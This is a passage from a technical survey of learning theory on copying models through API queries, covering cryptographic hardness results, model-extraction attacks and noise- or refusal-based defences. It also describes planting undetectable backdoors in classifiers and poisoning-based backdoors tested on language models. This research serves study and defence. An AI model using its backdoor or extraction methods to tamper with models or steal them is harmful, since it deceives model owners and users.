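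Someone copying a model through an API has more power than an eavesdropper. If the model is a decryption function, a membership query is a request to decrypt a chosen ciphertext. A scheme can be secure against eavesdroppers but not against someone who can make such requests. Queries can also make learning much easier. Kearns and Valiant prove that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples if certain cryptographic problems are hard, yet L\* learns them efficiently with queries.

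*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991; full version 1995) therefore starts from encryption that is secure against *chosen-ciphertext attack*. In this attack, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any strings, then receives a new ciphertext and must guess its message. Each message is a single bit, and the target classifier labels a string positive if it decrypts to 1.

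Suppose an efficient learner could predict this classifier's labels with at most 25% error. Someone attacking the encryption could run the learner and supply everything it needs:

1. For a membership query, the attacker requests the decryption of that string and passes on the answer.
2. For a random labelled example, the attacker flips a coin to choose a bit, encrypts it with the public key, and uses the bit as the label.
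3. For the input to classify, the attacker supplies the new ciphertext and takes the learner's prediction as the message.

The attacker would then guess the message correctly at least 75% of the time. Security requires that no efficient attacker do noticeably better than 50%, so no such learner exists. Even a learner that was right 51% of the time would break the scheme once the key was long enough.

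The argument applies whatever form the copy takes, whereas the NP-hardness results for decision trees covered only learners that must output a small tree. Servedio notes that results covering every form of output rest on stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems are hard on average and not just in the worst case.

Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently built the first encryption scheme of the required kind. Refined versions are secure if any one of three problems is hard: inverting RSA encryption, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising remainders of perfect squares modulo a number with unknown factors. Kearns and Valiant had also found ways to simplify decryption without weakening it. Angluin and Kharitonov combine these results to show that the following classes are hard to learn even with membership queries:

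- Boolean formulas, even if each feature appears at most three times
- threshold circuits of some constant depth
- unions or intersections of several finite automata
- nondeterministic automata and context-free grammars

The limit of three appearances comes from a construction that works on any formula. It replaces each appearance of a feature with a separate copy and adds conditions requiring all copies of that feature to agree. For six copies, it is enough that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on, with the sixth implying the first. Each copy then appears once in the formula and twice in the conditions. The learner can predict that the target will reject any query in which copies disagree, and every other query corresponds to one about the original formula.

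An attacker can efficiently learn a formula in which each feature appears only once by using both membership and equivalence queries. But the construction can also produce an AND of three such formulas. An attacker who could query each formula separately could copy all three, but one who sees only whether all three accept must solve a cryptographic problem to copy their AND.

Angluin and Kharitonov show that finite automata also become hard to learn, under the same assumptions, if the learner may query only strings from a restricted set.

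### Signatures and DNF formulas

DNF formulas aren't on this list, but Angluin and Kharitonov use digital signatures to prove a conditional result about them. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

Suppose a lender considers only applications whose data carry a credit bureau's signature. An attacker with some signed applications can change one feature at a time, but every change invalidates the signature, so the model rejects the altered application. The only queries that pass the signature check are repeats of the original applications, whose labels the attacker already has.

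Angluin and Kharitonov express this as a CNF formula, an AND of ORs. They extend the input with a signature and a step-by-step record of the signature check. Each step of the record depends on only a few earlier bits, so an AND of small conditions can verify the whole record. The larger formula accepts an input only if the original formula accepts the data and the signature is valid.

If an efficient method could learn CNF formulas with membership queries, someone with only random examples could generate a new pair of keys, sign each example, and run the method on the signed examples. If the method queries an input without a valid signature, the answer is "rejected". If it queries data from the sample, the answer is the known label. Any other query would require forging a signature. They can therefore answer every query without access to the target formula, so the method doesn't need membership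 queries. Exchanging "accept" and "reject" gives the same result for DNF.

If *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert even for polynomial-size circuits, then DNF formulas are either efficiently learnable from random examples alone or not efficiently learnable even with membership queries. The precise theorem limits how complicated the formula and the distribution of inputs can be.

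A result by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, described in *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), supports the pessimistic alternative. They showed that an efficient learner for DNF from random examples would give an efficient way to prove that random logic puzzles of a standard type have no solution. If proving this is as hard as researchers suspect, the signature argument implies that DNF is hard to learn with queries too.

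The argument depends on a special distribution of inputs, in which every useful example carries a signature that the learner can't produce. In the encryption argument, anyone can generate examples. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help in learning DNF when the learner can generate typical inputs itself.

Membership queries do help in learning DNF formulas when the inputs are uniformly random. Jackson gave a polynomial-time method for this case in 1997, and *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) extends Fourier methods to inputs whose features depend on one another, using a Bayesian network to describe the dependencies.

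For arbitrary distributions, *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns DNF formulas whose terms all have the same length. The algorithm uses random examples and membership queries and runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of a logarithm.

The learner starts from a positive input and flips random features, keeping a flip only if the label stays positive. Suppose the target is positive when features 1 and 2 are both 1 or both 0. From an input where both are 1, flipping either one gives a negative label, so neither ever changes. The other features become random. With 30 features, the end points of ten such walks agree on features 1 and 2, and there is only about a 5% chance that they all agree on at least one other feature. If they agree only on features 1 and 2, the learner has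 found the term "features 1 and 2 are both 1".

If terms overlap, a walk can drift from one to another. Alman and colleagues prove that enough walks still give a manageable list of candidates that very probably includes a real term. This holds for every DNF formula, but turning the list into an accurate copy requires terms of equal, or nearly equal, length.

### Few queries with a solver for NP problems

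A learner with a powerful enough solver could get around the cryptographic obstacles. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) summarises a 1996 result by Bshouty, Tamon and three co-workers. They proved that a randomised learner can identify any Boolean circuit in polynomial time, using polynomially many equivalence queries, if it can call a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

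Bshouty and his co-workers make the majority-vote strategy practical by polling only a random sample of candidates, whose vote is close enough to the full vote. Checking whether a circuit fits the counterexamples so far is easy, so the solver can help draw random circuits that do. For a target with s gates and n inputs, the hypothesis has on the order of sn + n log n gates. With 10,000 gates and 1,000 inputs, that is about ten million, ignoring constant factors.

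They also proved that if a learner with unlimited computing power can identify a class with polynomially many membership queries, then a learner with an NP solver can do so in expected polynomial time. The solver doesn't help with classes that need exponentially many queries, such as the rules with a single secret exception. If P equals NP, such a solver exists, and the encryption schemes and signatures in this section are insecure.

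### Neural networks that compute a pseudorandom function

Threshold circuits are the link to neural networks. A threshold gate works like a neuron with a sharp cutoff. If its weighted sum s is always a whole number, two ReLUs can imitate a gate with threshold t:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t).$$

This is 0 when s is below t and 1 otherwise. A ReLU network can therefore exactly imitate a threshold circuit when every input is 0 or 1.

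An attacker who can submit other numbers, such as 0.37, might learn more, because the sum can then fall between t − 1 and t, where the output reveals part of the calculation. The attacks that recover weights from kinks need this kind of access.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that some networks remain hard to learn anyway. They start with a *pseudorandom function*, which depends on a secret key and whose outputs look like coin flips to any efficient observer without the key, even one who chooses the inputs. They then add layers that round each number to 0 or 1, along with a penalty that grows when a number is too close to the cutoff for reliable rounding. If f is the pseudorandom function and z the submitted input, the network computes

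$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(f(\mathrm{round}(z)) - \mathrm{penalty}(z)\bigr).$$

Where rounding is unreliable, the penalty forces the output to 0. The penalty doesn't depend on the key, so anyone who knows f's value on the rounded bits can calculate the network's output at z. Submitting arbitrary real numbers therefore gives no more information about the key than submitting bits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no efficient learner can copy all such networks to within an average squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs, even though each query returns the exact output. To their knowledge, this was the first hardness result for queries over continuous inputs.

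Six hidden layers are enough under the *decisional Diffie-Hellman* (DDH) assumption. The assumption is that, in a suitable number system with a public base $g$, someone who sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but doesn't know $a$ or $b$ can't tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element. Under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption described earlier, a larger but fixed number of layers may be necessary.

At the other extreme, *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for learning networks with a single hidden layer. Chen and colleagues left open whether networks of intermediate depth can also be learned in polynomial time. Answering this seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be, an old problem in complexity theory.

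Shallower networks are already hard to learn when the learner gets random examples instead of queries. Chen and colleagues show this for two hidden layers, using a variant of LWE. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows it for one hidden layer when the outputs contain a little random noise.

These lower bounds are consistent with the successful attacks on trained networks with four or six hidden layers, because nobody designed those networks to hide a key.

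### Backdoors that no querier can find

A network can also be useful on ordinary inputs while containing cryptography that affects only a few other inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. A dishonest firm could add a signature check to the classifier. If the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives whatever decision the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

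The firm can use its key to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered models differ, even by querying both. Someone who has seen several applications changed this way still can't produce a new one.

The earlier lender with a secret 30-feature trigger was vulnerable to an attacker who could make about a billion queries. Here every application has an altered version close to it, but these versions are such a tiny share of all inputs that searching for one is infeasible.

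The backdoor prevents exact learning, but a thief loses very little as a result. A copy of the original classifier would pass any test the thief could run, and it wouldn't contain the firm's backdoor. An owner therefore couldn't plant such a backdoor as a hidden mark to recognise copies made through the API.

Anyone who inspects the altered model's internals might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. These backdoors work for two training methods, one of which produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The firm follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

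### Learners that must check their assumptions

Many fast query methods work only for a particular distribution of inputs. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) studies learners that must also handle the case where the inputs come from a different distribution. A *testable learner* either outputs a hypothesis or rejects the distribution. Any hypothesis it outputs must have error close to the lowest possible for the class, even when no function in the class fits perfectly. It must not reject the expected distribution.

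Lange and Qiao prove that queries can't make testable learning much easier than learning from random examples when the assumption about the distribution is guaranteed to hold and no function has to fit perfectly. For decision trees on uniform inputs, this removes the advantage of the Fourier method. It appears hard to find a few secret positions from random examples labeled with the noisy parity of the bits in those positions. If it is, no polynomial-time testable learner for decision trees exists, even with queries.

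To see why, suppose someone has random inputs whose labels either follow a rule in the class or are coin flips. They invent a random function, use it to answer the learner's queries, and keep only the examples whose labels agree with it. If the labels were coin flips, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner must output a hypothesis, which will be wrong on about half of new examples. If the labels followed a rule, the learner must either find an accurate hypothesis or reject the distribution.

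The two cases give different results, so this procedure detects whether there is a rule, even though its queries received only made-up answers. An earlier theorem turns an efficient detector of this kind into an efficient learner from random examples.

A thief can still test a finished copy by comparing it with the API on real inputs. Lange and Qiao's result matters only if the two disagree too often, because the thief may then have no efficient way to tell whether the assumed class was too narrow or the inputs had the wrong distribution.

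### The assumptions in December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. The attack bears on some of these cryptographic assumptions because LWE belongs to the same family of problems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. The attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations against the weakest security level of the current standards.

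A separate warning concerns older cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies didn't name the algorithms.

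One cryptographer inferred from the National Security Agency's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than expected. The security company Bitsight read it as only a list of things to check. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who, after a briefing, advised people to assume the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves.

| Assumption | What it makes hard to copy with queries | Position in early December 2026 |
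|---|---|---|
| RSA, factoring or recognising squares is hard | Boolean formulas, threshold circuits, intersections of automata | No public break, but possibly affected by the undisclosed weaknesses |
| DDH | ReLU networks with six hidden layers | The same; 256-bit elliptic curves are under particular suspicion |
| LWE | Threshold circuits and ReLU networks of some constant depth | No known efficient attack, conventional or quantum |

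A weakness in 256-bit curves wouldn't necessarily invalidate the theorems, which require attack time to grow faster than any polynomial in the key length. That could still be true even if today's keys were too short. A large quantum computer would be a bigger problem for the first two rows, because it could factor numbers and solve the Diffie-Hellman problem in polynomial time, but the results that use LWE would remain.

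### Trained models and ciphers

All these proofs use functions designed around a secret key. Companies train models on loan records, photographs or text, and there is no obvious reason why this training would produce a cipher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that lower bounds for arbitrary distributions are no substitute for studying natural data.

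Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of this objection for an attacker who plants a backdoor by adding labelled examples to a model's training data. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule that triggers the backdoor, so anyone with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

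Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules with secret keys. When the key was a single secret position, the models learned the backdoor, and a defender with the same number of examples could reconstruct it. When the rule was a cryptographic problem closely related to LWE, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance.

The same reasoning applies to a model's ordinary task. If an owner's training reliably produces at most 1% error, a thief who repeats it on a fresh sample of the same size gets a model that agrees with the owner's on at least 98% of typical inputs. But this thief needs the owner's training method, the same distribution of inputs and as many correct labels as the owner had. This amounts to training a competing model from scratch, which can cost as much as training the original. An API's labels also include the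 owner's model's mistakes, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

The argument also does not cover unusual inputs. Two models can agree on nearly all typical inputs and differ everywhere else, where their labels may depend on the random starting weights. Kaneko's theorem does not cover secrets that enter through the random numbers or directly through the weights, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues hide their backdoors from people who can inspect the whole model.

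The hardness theorems don't show that a typical trained model is safe from copying, but no theorem yet shows which trained models are easy to copy. Efficient query algorithms exist for classes defined by their form, such as small decision trees and networks with one hidden layer, but nobody has proved that training a deep network on natural data produces a function with a comparably simple form. Low logit rank is a candidate for such a form in language models because researchers have found that trained ones approximately have it, but the measured approximation is still too poor for the learning theorem to apply.

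## Wrong, randomised and refused answers

The attacks described so far need truthful answers, but a service can give wrong ones on purpose, most simply by reversing each label with a fixed probability. One wrong label was enough to mislead the binary search in the threshold example, and Lowd and Meek's search for the boundary of a linear classifier has the same weakness.

### Fresh noise and repeated queries

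If a service reverses 10% of its labels at random, choosing afresh each time an input is sent, an attacker can send each input several times and take the most common label. That label is wrong 2.8% of the time if the input is sent three times, and 0.9% if it is sent five times. The binary search over 16 thresholds uses four queries, so sending each one five times keeps the total risk of a mistake below 4% but takes 20 calls instead of four.

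Longer attacks need more repeats of each query, because a single wrong majority answer can ruin the copy. To keep the total risk below 5%, an attack with 900 queries needs 15 repeats of each, or 13,500 calls. An attack with 900,000 queries needs only 29.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the number of repeats always grows this slowly. If the service answers every input wrongly with probability at most ρ, and ρ is below ½, an attack that needs q truthful labels succeeds with

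$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

repeats of each query, where δ is the added risk of failure. For the 900-query attack this gives 123 repeats, so the formula is cautious. The error rate matters much more than the length of the attack. If the service reverses 40% of labels, each of the 900 queries needs about 370 repeats, which makes about 330,000 calls.

Some learners tolerate noise without repeating every query. The earlier 9-cent attack on linear classifiers relied on 900 truthful labels. When the service reversed 40% of labels, a noise-tolerant algorithm needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to copy a classifier with 64 features.

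Giving wrong answers 40% of the time would add only $3.56 to the cost of stealing the model, and it would make the service almost useless to customers. Even at a 10% error rate, a customer who wants fewer than 1% wrong answers has to buy every prediction five times. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that randomly flips 10% of predictions, on models that classify the nodes of a network, such as a social network. The defence made the service less accurate, and the paper's attack still outperformed the other attacks tested.

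Noise does more harm to attacks that solve equations for a linear model's weights. If the service adds independent noise to its numerical outputs, the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε queries to reach an average squared error of ε, according to *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025). The copy is no longer exact, but it keeps improving with more queries.

### Noise near the decision boundary

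The repetition argument fails if some inputs get a wrong label at least half the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, designed by Alabdulmohsin and co-workers. The service answers each query with a new linear classifier drawn from a distribution centred on the real one. Nearly all these classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, but for inputs close to it the two labels are almost equally likely.

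This defeats learners that search for the boundary, because most of their queries are close to it. On average, about half the labels they received in the experiments were wrong. Taking a majority vote didn't help, since the attacker couldn't tell which inputs had a wrong majority label.

A simpler learner still worked. It draws inputs uniformly from a sphere, adds those labelled positive, subtracts those labelled negative, and uses the direction of the total as its estimate of the weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0). The input (0.6, 0.8) is positive and (−0.6, 0.8) is negative, so the total is (1.2, 0), which points in the same direction as the true weights. An input such as (0.01, 1) may get the wrong label, but it barely changes the total's first coordinate, and random inputs on both sides cancel its effect on the second.

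The defence does increase the number of queries needed for a precise copy. Getting within about 0.1 of the true weights took at most 10,000 queries, but getting within 0.001 took about ten million, at a cost of $1,000. Without the defence, 900 queries were enough to get within 0.0001.

Alabdulmohsin and co-workers reported no notable loss of accuracy, so most customers wouldn't notice this defence. But people near the boundary may get a different decision if they submit the same application twice, which a lender might find hard to justify.

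### Errors that stay the same

A service can make repeating a query useless by always giving the same answer to the same input. For example, it could use a secret key and the input to decide whether to reverse the label. Researchers call such errors *persistent*.

The attacker then has to combine answers to different inputs. This is often easy with numerical features, because changing an applicant's income by one cent gives another chance of a correct label and almost never changes which label is correct. The Fourier method for decision trees already averages over many inputs. If the service reverses a random 10% of labels, 90% contribute to each coefficient with the right sign and 10% with the wrong sign, so the coefficient shrinks to about 0.8 of its true value. The coefficients of ½ in the lender's tree become 0.4, which is still easy to tell from zero.

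Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, expected the Fourier method to work despite errors of this kind. They also describe an algorithm by Ron and Rubinfeld that learns automata approximately, on uniformly random strings, despite a high rate of random persistent errors.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for an attacker who copies a linear classifier by sending n random inputs. The copy's error falls in proportion to 1/n even when the service randomly reverses fewer than half of the labels, and the noise changes only the constant factor. Real-valued random inputs practically never repeat, so it makes no difference here whether the errors are persistent.

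By contrast, moving the decision boundary slightly stops the copy from converging on the original. If the move changes the labels of 2% of customers' inputs, the copy stays wrong on about 2%, however many queries the attacker sends. But this protects only the hidden original, because the attacker still gets an increasingly accurate copy of the service that customers receive. Honest customers also get wrong labels on the same 2% of inputs.

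### A limited number of lies

Random errors cancel out in an average, but a service could choose its wrong answers to do as much damage as possible. Angluin and colleagues study this case using an adversary that picks up to ℓ inputs and always gives the wrong label for them. Answers to equivalence queries remain correct, and the learner must still identify the target exactly.

Their general method works for any class where changing a member's label on a few inputs produces another member, though perhaps a larger one. Decision trees and automata are both such classes. In a decision tree over n features, for example, changing the label of one input adds at most n tests, because the tree can check that input's remaining features one by one.

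Suppose the learner runs an ordinary algorithm for trees and the service gives wrong answers on five inputs. The answers all fit a tree that matches the target except on those five inputs, so the algorithm must finish within its usual bound for a tree of that size, unless a counterexample reveals a wrong answer first. If the algorithm proposes this tree, the equivalence query, which is answered correctly, returns one of the five inputs as a counterexample. The learner records the correct label and restarts, without querying that input again. Each restart removes one wrong answer, so there are at most six runs.

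Five lies can increase a tree with 32 leaves and 30 features to 182 leaves. Bshouty's bound is then 8,373 equivalence queries per run and 50,238 in total, compared with 273 when every answer is truthful. The number of queries remains polynomial in the number of lies.

Changing a monotone DNF formula's value on a single input can make the function non-monotone, so a formula with exceptions may fall outside the class. Angluin and colleagues therefore extend the class with a table of exceptions and give an algorithm for learning the larger class. They also give a faster method for ordinary monotone formulas. A wrong answer can lead the learner to add a false term, which it deletes when a later counterexample that the target labels negative reveals the mistake. The learner also uses each counterexample to correct other answers, because if a payment is truly positive, so is every payment with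 the same features and more.

The table shows the resulting upper bounds for 20 terms, 30 features and five affected inputs. For refused answers, the copy may label the five refused inputs either way.

| Answers to membership queries | Equivalence queries | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 21 | 600 |
| Five refused | 21 | 750 |
| Five wrong | 176 | 79,050 |

However, an attacker can't rely on correct answers to equivalence queries, because the random tests usually used in their place go through the same API, which mislabels the same inputs. With membership queries alone, even one wrong label can make exact learning impossible. If two functions in the class differ on only one input, the service can return identical labels for both, and no number of calls will tell them apart.

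Giving a few wrong answers is a weak defence against someone who wants an approximate copy, because a copy that reproduces five wrong answers is wrong on only five inputs. To affect the copy's ordinary predictions, the service would have to give wrong answers on inputs that customers send.

### Refused answers

A refusal hinders the attacker less than a wrong answer because the attacker knows which label is missing. Angluin and colleagues show that a conjunction without negated features can be learned with at most nℓ + n + 1 membership queries, where n is the number of features and ℓ is the number of refusals. With 30 features and five refusals, that is 181 queries. The copy may be wrong on the refused inputs, but this hardly matters to an attacker who wants to resell predictions, since the original model doesn't answer them either.

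Some classes are much more sensitive. Angluin and colleagues construct one with ten "address" inputs, whose labels form a binary number from 0 to 1,023. This number identifies which of 1,024 blocks of 11 inputs contains the only other positive input. With truthful answers, the learner reads the address with ten queries and finds the positive input with ten more. If the service refuses to label the address inputs, the learner has to search every block in the worst case, which takes at least 11,263 queries. Proper equivalence queries don't prevent this. The class was built for the proof, though, and few real models are likely to concentrate so much information in ten answers.

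### Rejected and transformed inputs

Lang and Baum ran into a practical form of this problem in 1992, when they tried to train a neural network by asking people to label images of handwritten digits. The algorithm often asked about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled them inconsistently. A deployed classifier can easily label such images, but its owner can add a filter that rejects them.

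According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), these filters rely on customers usually sending inputs that resemble the training data, while attackers often don't. The defense in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) uses the same assumption to give uninformative answers to unusual inputs, and is designed to keep normal accuracy on other inputs.

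A filter can block the methods that benefit most from choosing inputs. The method for monotone DNF, for example, needs labels for payments with very few features. If the service rejects such payments, the number of refusals can be very large, and bounds that grow with ℓ no longer help.

Filters also reject honest customers whose circumstances are unusual. Some services instead compare each query with earlier ones, because repetition and binary search both produce many similar inputs. Hooda et al. analyse such detectors in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, but for a different attack, in which someone alters an input until the model misclassifies it. They prove limits on how many attacks a detector can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

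Under a strong cryptographic assumption about how hard it is to learn noisy parities, no efficient detector that sees only the queries can let ordinary customers use a small decision tree freely and still stop every extraction attack. Some attacks can make their queries look like ordinary ones.

A service may also transform an input before classifying it. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debt and the ratio between them, but applicants submit only the first two. An attacker can't change the ratio while keeping income and debt fixed, so a method that varies one feature at a time requires inputs that don't exist. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out a similar problem for *kernel* classifiers, which apply a linear rule to transformed features. An attack on the linear rule is sound only if some real input produces each set of features it queries.

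If the transformation is already part of the model, it does not make the service worse for customers. The attacker can instead copy the combined function from submitted input to label, which is all that a customer uses, but this function may not belong to any class with a known learning algorithm. If the service adds random changes to inputs as a defence, honest customers whose inputs lie near a decision boundary can get wrong answers.

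### What recent guarantees cover

Wang and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how much error it causes in the attacker's copy for a given loss of service quality. Independent noise does poorly by this measure, so they design errors that depend on one another and on the attacker's inputs. They prove that an attacker who fits polynomials can end up with a copy whose error is many times larger than the error customers receive.

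They also tested a defence of this type on a hate-speech detector. Without the defence, about $10 of queries produced a copy with 90% of the original's performance, whereas labelling the original training data would have cost over $1,000. With it, the copy put nearly every sentence in the same class. But the theory mostly assumes that the attacker sends all its queries at once. Wang and colleagues leave open how to defend against an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer, as L\* and most other exact learning algorithms do.

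Other recent guarantees have different limits. *Let Them Steal* (2026) bounds how much an attacker can gain in a formal game, but assumes the attacker knows nothing about the defence. *CREDIT* (2026) adds noise to a model's internal representations and gives guarantees for deciding whether a suspicious model is a copy. This may help an owner after a theft, but it doesn't prevent one. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that hiding predictions isn't always enough. If a service uses linear predictions to choose the best available option, the chosen options alone can determine the predictor up to a constant factor.

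For language models, the evidence is mostly experimental. *DistillGuard* (2026) finds that altering outputs is generally not enough to stop someone from training a copy on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from rewriting the model's written reasoning, which made the text much less useful for training without reducing the accuracy of the model's answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) notes that the defender can't control how an attacker processes the responses before training on them, so a result against one way of training may not hold for another.
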